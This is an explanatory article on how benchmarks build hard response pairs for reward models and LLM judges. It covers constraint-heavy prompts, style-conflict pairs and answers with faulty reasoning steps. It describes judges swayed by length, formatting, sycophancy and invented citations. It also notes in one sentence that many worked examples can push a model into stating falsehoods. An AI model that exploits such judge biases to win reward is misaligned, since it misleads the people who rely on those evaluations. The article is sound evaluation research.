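These measures miss some prompts whose responses are hard to compare, such as the blockchain prompt. It states one formal constraint, covers one topic, needs little reasoning and involves no tools, so nearly every scheme would classify it as simple. A pipeline that kept only complex prompts might discard it.

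### Does a complex prompt make a hard pair?

A complex prompt makes a comparison hard only if the two responses are close in quality. In a hypothetical example, the response preferred by the benchmark meets every requirement, and the rejected one breaks exactly one. A judge checks each requirement separately and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It picks the response with fewer apparent failures and tosses a coin if they tie.

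| Requirements in the prompt | Requirements the rejected response breaks | Judge's expected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 |
| 10 | 1 | 72 |
| 10 | 5 | over 99 |

Across the first three rows, the only real difference between the responses stays the same size, but the judge makes more mistakes about everything else. In the last row, the prompt is as long as in the row above, but the rejected response is so poor that the mistakes hardly matter. Under RubricBench's any-of rule, both ten-requirement pairs could pass on prompt complexity alone.

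A judge may not need to check every requirement, since one obvious failure, such as a chicken recipe for a vegetarian dinner, can decide the comparison.

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on real judges. They report that judges are less accurate when prompts contain more constraints, when the constraints combine in more complicated ways, and when the responses are better. The last result fits the calculation above, because good responses have fewer failures that distinguish them. The rankings from the best judge they tested, Gemini-3-Pro, had a correlation of 0.61 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect agreement. People reached 0.76, and every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2.

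The method of choosing pairs helps make the comparisons fair. A pair qualifies only if the chosen response meets every constraint the rejected one meets, and at least one more. If one response keeps to the word limit but uses the wrong format, and the other does the reverse, the pair doesn't qualify, because the label would depend on which constraint matters more. Both responses to a prompt also come from the same language model, so differences in writing style help a judge less.

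Judges have particular trouble noticing when a response breaks a constraint. Gemini-3-Pro has an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 0.91 for recognising constraints that a response meets and 0.68 for recognising ones it breaks. People score 0.92 and 0.74. A long list of requirements makes this worse if most of them are met, because the judge has to find the one failure that decides the comparison among many requirements that are met.

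In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the responses fully satisfy 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that answered "yes" every time would be right on 85% of them. Lee and colleagues find that strong overall results can hide weak detection of partial and complete failures.

Their data also separate the number of constraints from other kinds of difficulty:

| Group | Constraints per prompt | Words per prompt | Constraints not fully met (%) |
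|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.7 | 39 | 8 |
| Hard | 6.5 | 60 | 13 |
| Complex | 4.5 | 228 | 24 |

The complex prompts have fewer constraints than the hard ones, but the model that wrote the responses failed a larger share of them. Constraint count and failure rate therefore rank the two groups in opposite orders. This is again evidence about how hard it is to write a good response. The higher failure rate could even make some of the complex comparisons easier, because a judge has more failures to find.

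Evidence on whether a prompt's structure makes it harder to judge is mixed. Pan and colleagues conclude that judges find compositional prompts, such as those with conditions and sequences, the most difficult. On the harder half of their benchmark, nine of the twelve judges have their lowest F1 scores on these prompts. But by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements, compositional prompts are the hardest type for only five judges and the easiest for four. The F1 result may therefore be partly due to how rare one of the two answers is in that group.

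Pan and colleagues also varied how many requirements a judge had to check at once. GPT-4.1 reached 82% balanced accuracy when it checked each requirement separately and 70% when it checked the whole list in one pass. A smaller Qwen model dropped from 77% to 70%. This is a better test of the effect of the number of requirements than comparing different prompts, because the responses and requirements stay the same. The size of the drop is less certain, because the way the benchmark was built favours separate checking. Pan and colleagues chose requirements on which judges had disagreed during a single pass through the list, and many of the labels come from judges who later agreed when they checked each requirement separately.

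Outside such disputed cases, checking one requirement at a time may be fairly easy. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn instruction following, reports that language models can reliably judge whether a response meets a single constraint. Judging seems to become difficult when a judge has to track many constraints at once or identify unstated ones.

A benchmark builder could record how many requirements a prompt contains and how many of them separate the two responses. If a prompt has ten requirements, a pair of responses that differs on one is a better candidate for a hard benchmark than a pair that differs on six. The single difference should still matter to the user, or the pair will test only how well an evaluator handles trivia.

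## Pairs in which the worse response looks better

A judge looking for one broken requirement among ten has a harder job if the response that breaks it is also twice as long as the other and neatly laid out under headings, because the polish gives the judge a reason to choose it. Some benchmark builders find such pairs by searching existing comparisons for cases in which people preferred the plainer response. Others have a language model rewrite responses so that the worse one gains length, formatting or confidence that the better one lacks.

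### Finding conflicts in existing data

Zhang and colleagues took the first route for RubricBench. A pair passes their surface-bias test if the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, better formatted or more confident in tone. Only one of these is needed, so the other features may favour the chosen response. For example, a rejected response with tidy headings qualifies even if it is half as long as the chosen one, and an evaluator that favours long answers may then judge the pair correctly.

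In *BiasReducer* (September 2026), a paper on correcting biased reward models, Liu, Miao and colleagues use a test set that excludes such mixed cases. The set, Arena-StyleConflict, comes from Arena Human Preference 140K, a collection of votes from a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They keep single-turn English conversations that don't involve code and have a clear winner. From these, they select pairs in which the rejected response is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and has at least as much Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. The set holds 1,000 of these pairs, with no response rewritten.

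Five reward models average 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, with scores from 20.3% to 50.7%. Four of them do worse than random guessing. Something about these pairs clearly leads the models to prefer the wrong response, but length and formatting may not fully explain it.

In an invented example, two answers respond to "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The first says six minutes, then cold water. The second says ten minutes and runs to 300 words under four headings. The voter prefers the first, perhaps because its time is right or perhaps because it is shorter. A reward model that scores the second higher may be rewarding the headings, or it may be failing to detect that ten minutes is too long. The vote and the word counts can't separate these explanations. Length also affects quality here, since a short answer suits the question.

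Selecting pairs in which voters chose the shorter response probably also raises the share of mistaken votes. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a paper on removing reward-model biases by reweighting the training data, cites earlier findings that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Pairs won by the shorter response are therefore the smaller group, and that group also includes pairs in which a voter meant to pick the longer response but clicked the wrong button.

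### Writing a wrong answer that appeals

Benchmark builders who create their own pairs can decide what is wrong with the rejected response. An early example is LLMBar, the source of the adversarial pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways of producing a response that reads well but doesn't do what the user asked.

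The largest group, with 134 pairs, uses neighbouring instructions. For each instruction, the team searched the same dataset for the most similar other instruction that still fell below a similarity threshold. If the first asked for three causes of the First World War, the second might ask for three consequences. The preferred response was a weak 7-billion-parameter model's answer to the original instruction, and the rejected response was an existing answer to the neighbouring instruction from a stronger model or a person. This reverses the pattern in RewardBench's Chat section, where the better response nearly always comes from the stronger model.

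For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly for an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. Most attempts failed because the answer was either correct or obviously bad, leaving only 47 pairs. The team wrote the remaining 46 themselves. They discarded candidates that a set of ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then checked and edited the rest by hand.

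Expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels, compared with 63% and 66% in two earlier collections of ordinary preferences. GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 93.5% of the 100 pairs from existing datasets, and averaged 73.1% over the four adversarial groups. But when the worse response answers a different instruction, it differs from the better one in almost every way. A judge's preference for it shows that the judge overlooked the mismatch, but not which feature attracted the judge.

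RM-Bench separates the two more carefully by producing several versions of each response. For its chat questions, Liu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of chat models, and removed 286 that had nothing to do with facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?"
2. GPT-4o answered the remaining 519 prompts. These answers became the chosen responses.
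3. GPT-4o then received the chosen response along with 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a text with an error. In one example, the human knee acquires a third cruciate ligament. In another, two operating systems appear in a list of web browsers. The corrupted answer became the rejected response.
4. Annotators checked that the chosen response was correct and that the rejected one really contained an error. If either failed, the prompt was dropped.

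The long run of examples in step 3 is a known way to get a model to do something it would normally avoid, in this case stating falsehoods. The paper's text gives 183 as the number of surviving chat prompts, but its statistics table lists 129, and the averages that Liu, Miao and colleagues later report fit the smaller number.

Inserted errors account for only about a tenth of RM-Bench, because the other domains use different methods:

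| Domain | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | the same answer with an inserted error |
| Mathematics | 529 | correct answer from GPT-4o | incorrect answer from GPT-4o |
| Code | 228 | correct program from GPT-4o | incorrect program from GPT-4o |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | GPT-4o's helpful answer | refusal by GPT-4o under over-cautious instructions |
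| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |

In the first four rows, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so an evaluator can't identify the better one by recognising a stronger model's style. In the last row, the responses come from different models, but a refusal differs so much from bomb-making instructions that the models' styles hardly matter.

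### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with plenty of formatting, so Liu and colleagues treat its original responses as the most elaborate of three styles. They have GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. They do this for both the chosen and the rejected response.

Each prompt now has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. Liu and colleagues arrange them in a three-by-three matrix and record the evaluator's accuracy in each cell.

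| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In the normal cells, the two responses have the same style. In the easy cells, the correct response is more elaborate, so a bias toward length and formatting helps an evaluator choose correctly. In the hard cells, the wrong response is more elaborate. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of three cells, and the overall score is the average of all nine.

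The Schrödinger's cat answers discussed earlier show why the same evaluator can do well in one cell and badly in another. The wrong term lowered the answer's reward by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

There is no fourth answer that has both the correct term and the extra clause. If we assume that the clause would also add 0.19 to the correct answer's 4.48, such an answer would score 4.67, and the reward gaps would be:

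| Comparison | Gap in favour of the correct answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the clause, wrong without it | 4.67 − 4.47 = 0.20 | right |
| Both without the clause | 4.48 − 4.47 = 0.01 | right |
| Correct without the clause, wrong with it | 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18 | wrong |

These correspond to an easy, a normal and a hard comparison. Let d be the reward a model gives for being correct and s the total bonus it gives for a more elaborate style. If the two add up, the correct response's score minus the incorrect one's is d + s in an easy comparison, d in a normal one and d − s in a hard one. The model fails the hard comparison whenever s is larger than d. This could happen because it rewards style heavily or because it penalizes the error only slightly, and its accuracy on normal comparisons helps distinguish the two causes.

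Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in the original paper, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. It evidently detected many of the errors when both responses had the same style. The 28-point drop from normal to hard comes from the change in style and anything else the rewriting changed.

### Seven kinds of surface appeal

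RM-Bench varies length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues mention other preferences that it doesn't test, such as one reward model's strong preference for code without explanation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, test a wider range of twelve biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They classify seven of these as superficial quality. The others involve matters such as the order of the responses and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

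Bias in a judge is different from a plain mistake. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36, however the answer is written, has made a factual error. A judge is biased if it would normally reject a wrong answer but accepts it once an impressive citation is added. Researchers can test for bias by changing an answer's style, keeping its content the same, and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

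To build the test, Zhou, Huang and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the sources of RubricBench. Except in the length test, they used only pairs whose rejected response was at most twice as long as the chosen one, so that a large difference in length would not obscure the feature being tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses to reduce the feature in the chosen one and add it to the rejected one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten responses, and the team kept only the pairs for which its choice matched the original human preference.

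The paper illustrates each bias with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The last three columns of the table give each evaluator's *bias sensitivity rate*, in per cent:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the rewrite but wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the rewrite}}$$

| Bias | What the wrong answer adds | Pairs kept | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
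|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | a reference to detailed examination of the decimals | 291 | 66.0 | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Authority | a citation of an impressive-sounding book | 380 | 28.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Beauty | a heading and bold text | 304 | 41.1 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| Assertiveness | "undoubtedly" | 351 | 35.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy | agreement with the user's mistaken belief | 295 | 39.7 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
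| Sentiment | excitement about the result | 397 | 22.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Concreteness | extra decimal places and a made-up difference | 362 | 45.5 | 1.7 | 7.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the three, is easily misled by everything in the table. The other two mostly ignore invented citations and confident adverbs, but attractive formatting reverses about a fifth of their correct verdicts. This gives some support to RubricBench's formatting test and RM-Bench's use of Markdown. The support for RubricBench's tone test is weaker, at least for these evaluators.

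The bias sensitivity rate counts only changes from correct verdicts to wrong ones. A judge that scores two responses almost equally may change its verdict after any rewording, and some of those changes correct a wrong verdict. Over all the biases that apply to it, the Skywork model changed 288 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 243 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 1.5 points, from 83.0% to 81.5%, although its overall bias sensitivity rate was 11.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly biased, since it changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones.

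### What else a rewrite changes

Both rewritten benchmarks depend on a language model changing the style of a response without changing its quality. The length figures for RM-Bench suggest that this didn't always work. GPT-4o was told to remove the Markdown and leave the content alone, yet the chosen safety responses shrank from an average of 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 172. Markdown symbols can hardly account for more than half of a response, so some of the content was probably removed too. The same step shortened the chosen code responses by only about 5%.

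The difference in style within a "hard" pair also varies by domain. A concise chosen response averages 40 tokens in chat and 503 in code. A detailed wrong answer is about ten times as long as a concise right one in chat, but only 1.24 times as long in code, which would be too small a difference to qualify for either RubricBench or Arena-StyleConflict.

Even responses in the same style can differ in length and content. In chat, detailed rejected responses average 406 tokens and detailed chosen ones 351. In RM-Bench's full example about Schrödinger's cat, the detailed correct answer describes Schrödinger as Austrian and dates the thought experiment to 1935, while the detailed wrong answer leaves out both facts. In the Markdown versions, only the correct answer mentions the Geiger counter and the hammer. An evaluator could choose the correct answer because it is more informative, without noticing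 that the other confuses superposition with entanglement.

JudgeBiasBench filters out rewrites that change the quality of a response, which removed 1,120 of the 3,500 pairs in the seven groups. The length group lost the most, 209 of 500, probably because changing a response's length often changes its content. Lengthening a response can improve it by adding something useful, and shortening the chosen response can remove something the user needed.

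JudgeBiasBench's filter removes a pair if Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses differently from the label after the rewrite. The rewrite may have changed which response is better, or the new style may have led Gemini to the wrong choice, so the filter also removes some of the pairs that would mislead a strong judge. LLMBar's filter has nearly the opposite effect, since it removes pairs that a set of judges mostly gets right.

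Rewriting can also leave traces unrelated to the intended feature. Liu, Miao and colleagues use rewritten responses to find the part of a reward model that responds to a feature such as confidence. They set aside a component for changes shared by all their rewrites, because otherwise they might mistake signs of rewriting for signs of confidence. RM-Bench partly avoids this problem because its right and wrong answers go through the same steps. When both are concise, for example, GPT-4o has summarised both.

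Mined pairs avoid all of these problems, but as in the egg example, the responses differ in many ways and the label may reflect any of those differences. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested the same five reward models on all three benchmarks, and the results show how much the choice of method matters. The JudgeBiasBench column gives accuracy on the rewritten pairs for the seven superficial biases.

| Reward model | Arena-StyleConflict (%) | RM-Bench, hard cells (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) |
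|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9 | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2 | 48.9 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1 | 50.9 | 70.1 |

InternLM2 ranks first on the mined pairs and last on JudgeBiasBench. The Skywork model ranks first on both sets of rewritten pairs but fourth on the mined pairs. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who used only one of these benchmarks could easily choose a model that does poorly on another.

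Subject matter explains part of the difference. A third of the RM-Bench pairs are about safety, where the five models average 84.7% even on the hard comparisons. On the hard chat comparisons they average 26.1%, below their 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, so rewritten pairs aren't inherently easier. The overall average also depends on how the domains are weighted. Liu, Miao and colleagues count every pair equally, and their figures average 52.5%. Wang and colleagues note that the official scoring gives the four domains equal weight, which would lower the average to 46.0%.

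### When the shorter response is usually right

If a builder selects pairs because the rejected response is longer, an evaluator can score well by picking the shorter one. Suppose that 40% of the pairs in a benchmark got in because the rejected response was longer, and that length gives no clue in the other 60%. The 40% is invented, since Zhang and colleagues do not report how many RubricBench pairs passed on length. "Pick the shorter" gets every pair in the first group right and half of those in the second:

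$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

The rule scores 70% without using the content of either response. If p is the share of pairs selected for their length, the rule's score is (1 + p)/2.

The assumption about the other 60% probably overestimates how well the rule does. The first group takes every pair with a much longer rejected response, so the second group has none of these but still contains pairs with a much longer chosen response. For example, a builder might start with 200 pairs in which length doesn't predict which response was chosen, then keep every pair whose rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, and half of the others because they meet some other condition.

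| Longer response | Pairs in the pool | Pairs kept | "Pick the shorter" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, at least 1.5 times as long | 50 | 50 | right |
| Rejected, by less than that | 50 | 25 | right |
| Chosen, by less than that | 50 | 25 | wrong |
| Chosen, at least 1.5 times as long | 50 | 25 | wrong |

The first group again makes up 40% of the benchmark, or 50 of the 125 pairs. But the rule is right on 75 of the 125 pairs, or 60%. If people prefer longer responses overall, as they did in the datasets that Wang and colleagues mention, the score would fall further. The size of the shortcut in RubricBench therefore has to be measured.

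In Arena-StyleConflict, the rejected response is longer in all 1,000 pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter response scores 100%. The same rule would have a perfect bias sensitivity rate of 0% on JudgeBiasBench's length test if the rewrites worked as intended. Whenever the rule is right about the original pair, the chosen response is already shorter, and the rewrite only widens the difference. A rate of 0% normally indicates that length has no effect on a judge, but this rule considers only length.

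Nobody would use such a rule as a reward model, but a developer trying to correct a model's bias toward long answers could overcorrect and bias it against them. The benchmark would then score the new bias as an improvement.

RM-Bench's full matrix prevents this because every contrast in style appears in both directions. Number the styles 1 to 3 and let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy when the chosen response has style i and the rejected one has style j. Suppose that an evaluator looks only at style and prefers style i to style j in a share p of comparisons. It is right with frequency p when the correct response has style i, and with frequency 1 − p when the two styles change places, so

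$$a_{ij} + a_{ji} = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

An evaluator that judges only by style scores 50% overall, whichever style it favors. Each hard cell is matched by an easy cell with the styles swapped, and the evaluator's accuracy across the two averages 50%. In the normal cells, both responses have the same style, so the evaluator has to guess and again scores 50%. RMGAP uses the same idea by making each response the right answer to one request and the wrong answer to another.

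The first two rows of this table show that the hard cells alone offer no such protection. The other rows describe real reward models, two from the original RM-Bench results and one that Wang and colleagues trained twice.

| Evaluator | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the plainer style | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Always picks the more elaborate style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
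| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

"Pick the shorter" gives almost the same results as the first row. In chat, the rejected response tends to be slightly longer even at the same style level, so this rule would probably score a little above 50% in the normal cells. In code, some of the more elaborate responses may not be longer.

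SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy of the twenty models that Liu and colleagues list, 13 points ahead of the next, but it ranks only fourteenth overall. It does better when the correct answer is the plainer one, which suggests that it slightly favors plain responses. Its normal accuracy is seven points below the Skywork model's, so it is worse at finding the error when style doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues chose training weights intended to lower easy accuracy and raise hard accuracy. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the average barely moved. The model became much less dependent on style, as intended, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Normal accuracy fell slightly. Reporting only the hard result would have made the change look like a large gain in judgement.

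The same question applies to the main results of *BiasReducer*. Its corrections raise the average score of the five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard cells and by 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict, but a preference for plain, short responses also raises scores on both tests. Liu, Miao and colleagues limit the strength of each correction by checking how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, so an extreme overcorrection is unlikely. Results on the easy and normal cells would show whether a milder one occurred.

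A builder using mined pairs can get the same protection as the full matrix by adding pairs in which the longer response is better. For each pair whose rejected response is 1.6 times as long as the chosen one, the builder would add another with roughly the reverse ratio. Always picking the shorter response would then score 50%. The added pairs are easy for most current evaluators and would raise the average score, so the builder would need to report accuracy on each half separately. A large difference between the two would reveal a bias toward longer or shorter responses.

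## Pairs that turn on an error in the reasoning

Two responses that match in length, layout and tone can be hard to compare when one of them makes an error at a single step. Mathematics, science and coding prompts produce many such pairs. A program can often check the final answer, but that check doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is sound, so these pairs are harder to label than they look.

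### How a final answer misleads

Suppose a prompt asks for 16/64 in its lowest terms, and a response reasons as follows:

1. The digit 6 appears in both the top and the bottom, so cancel it.
2. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is correct, but the method is invalid because it would wrongly turn 13/36 into 1/6. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraction to illustrate right answers that depend on a numerical coincidence.

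The opposite case appears in Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, an early benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. A small language model had to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Its solution, slightly condensed, runs:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°).
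3. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which gives n = 28.

Steps 1 and 3 are correct. Step 2 cites a true property but gives the wrong formula for it. Symmetry about 180° means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and the correct answer is 152. A judge that recognises the property but doesn't test the formula could easily accept the solution.

A program that compares final answers would accept the fraction solution and reject the cosine one. The fraction solution is good enough for someone who only wants the value of 16/64, but a student who copies its method will get the next fraction wrong, and a developer who rewards it in training reinforces a method that usually fails.

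### RubricBench looks at the judges' reasoning

The process filter in RubricBench is meant to find pairs whose better response can't be identified reliably from the final answer. Zhang and colleagues have several judge models write out their reasoning about each pair, and the pair passes if this reasoning contains at least two distinct fallacies. They list three typical kinds. In an invented example, a user wants a nut-free dessert that takes less than half an hour, and a judge compares two recipes:

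| Fallacy | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated step | The user asked for a vegan dessert, so the recipe with eggs fails. |
| Logical inconsistency | Recipe A takes 50 minutes and recipe B takes 20, so A is quicker. |
| Loss of the prompt's constraints | Nuts are not allowed, but the almond cake is the more impressive dessert and wins. |

Any two of these would be enough. The paper gives a real example of the last kind, from a later experiment in which the judges had human rubrics. A user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that response B was incomplete, but chose it because it explained the problem better.

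The paper's introduction describes process failures differently, giving "reasoning traces with logical errors" as its example. Most readers would take this to mean the reasoning in the responses. The method section describes a filter on the reasoning of the judges, and the two approaches select different pairs:

| | Judges reason soundly | Judges commit two fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| A response contains a faulty step | kept only by a filter on responses | kept by both filters |
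| Neither response contains a faulty step | kept by neither | kept only by a filter on judges |

The cosine solution belongs in the top left cell if the judges all notice the bad formula. A filter on responses would keep it because it contains an error, even though these judges spot the error easily. The dessert recipes belong in the bottom right. Neither recipe contains reasoning that could be wrong, but a filter on judges would keep the pair because the judges make mistakes on it. A filter on judges therefore comes closer to measuring difficulty, though the result depends on which judges are used. It gives little evidence of whether a benchmark tests the ability to detect bad reasoning in responses.

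Such a filter may also exclude some of the pairs that are best at misleading judges. A judge that overlooks the bad formula might write "Step 2 correctly uses the symmetry of cosine" and continue without contradicting itself. That sentence is false, but only a reader who checks the trigonometry will count it as a fallacy. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether people or a model counted the fallacies. A model that made the same mistake as the judges would find no fallacy in their reasoning, and the filter would exclude the pair.

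They also don't name the judge models or say whether both fallacies have to occur in the same trace. That requirement could greatly reduce the number of pairs selected. Suppose that five judges each have an independent 20% chance of committing a single fallacy, and that no two commit the same one. Then no trace contains two fallacies, but the five traces together contain at least two for 26% of pairs.

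The rule doesn't require a wrong verdict either. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a paper on models that check solutions step by step, distinguishes under-critical mistakes, where the model accepts a faulty step, from over-critical ones, where it rejects a sound step. A judge comparing two responses can make one mistake of each kind and still choose the better response. The pair would pass the filter because of the judge's bad reasoning, but RubricBench's main score is pairwise accuracy, so an evaluator that later reasons the same way would get full credit for the pair.

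### Pairing one model's right and wrong answers

A more objective method starts with questions that have checkable answers. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o each question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one for each. They argue that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. One model writes both responses, as in RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs, so a judge can't pick the correct one by recognizing a stronger model's style.

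The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and from two regularly updated collections, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. Automatic checkers sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check each answer and removed responses on which the two checks disagreed. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

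| Evaluator | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| PandaLM | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |

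All five date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how hard the pairs are for current models. The wide lead of o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, does suggest that this kind of reasoning helps.

The scoring makes judges look worse than they would on an ordinary pairwise test. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a guessing rate of 50%, but a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. One that always chose the first response would score zero. PandaLM, an early judge model, probably scores 13% because its verdicts change with the order, not because it prefers wrong answers. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o's 56.6% is compatible with an accuracy of 57% to 78% on single comparisons. The Skywork reward model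 scores each response separately, so order can't affect it and its guessing rate is 50%. Its apparent tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore overstates its relative accuracy.

The choice of model to write the responses also affects the ranking. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o (%) | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
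|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Claude scores nearly eight points higher than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs but nine points lower on Claude's own pairs, so a developer comparing the two judges would get opposite rankings from the two sets.

On JudgeBench, judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, close to its score as a judge. A score near the middle is expected, because the questions were chosen for being ones it got right only some of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were even closer, at 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. The results varied by subject, with all four models in the comparison doing better at writing programs than at judging them, but better at judging mathematics answers than at producing them.

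PPE's correctness set uses repeated sampling on a larger scale. It has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts, which come from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. If 16 of the responses to a prompt are right and 16 are wrong, there are 256 possible pairs of one right and one wrong response. PPE is mainly meant to predict how well a reward model will work in training.

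Both benchmarks label a response by its result, so a response can be labeled correct even if its reasoning is faulty. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Four responses are sound, two reach the right answer through a faulty step, and four are wrong. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives 24 pairs, and in eight of them the chosen response contains the faulty step. Pairing the sound responses with the flawed ones that reach the same answer would give another eight pairs. These would be the best test of whether an evaluator checks the reasoning, but the method can't create them because it labels both responses correct.

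### How often correct answers contain faulty steps

Zheng and colleagues made the first solid estimate. They collected solutions by twelve open models to problems from four mathematics datasets, and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the earliest error in each solution. Three experts read every solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded any solution on which fewer than three experts agreed. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers from each dataset.

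| Source of the problems | Correct-answer solutions | Solutions with an error | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 200 | 7 | 3.5 |
| MATH, competition problems | 500 | 94 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad-level problems | 500 | 259 | 51.8 |

The ten-response example above has about the same rate as OlympiadBench. If a benchmark checked only final answers on Omni-MATH problems, about half of its chosen responses would contain a faulty step.

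The shares depend on what counts as an error. The experts marked wrong calculations and invalid deductions, but also missing justifications, which a less strict reader might accept. The shares are also uncertain because about 30% of the solutions the experts read were discarded. Experts agreed less readily on faulty solutions than on sound ones, so faulty solutions may be overrepresented among the discards. In addition, the solutions came from models that are now old and weak.

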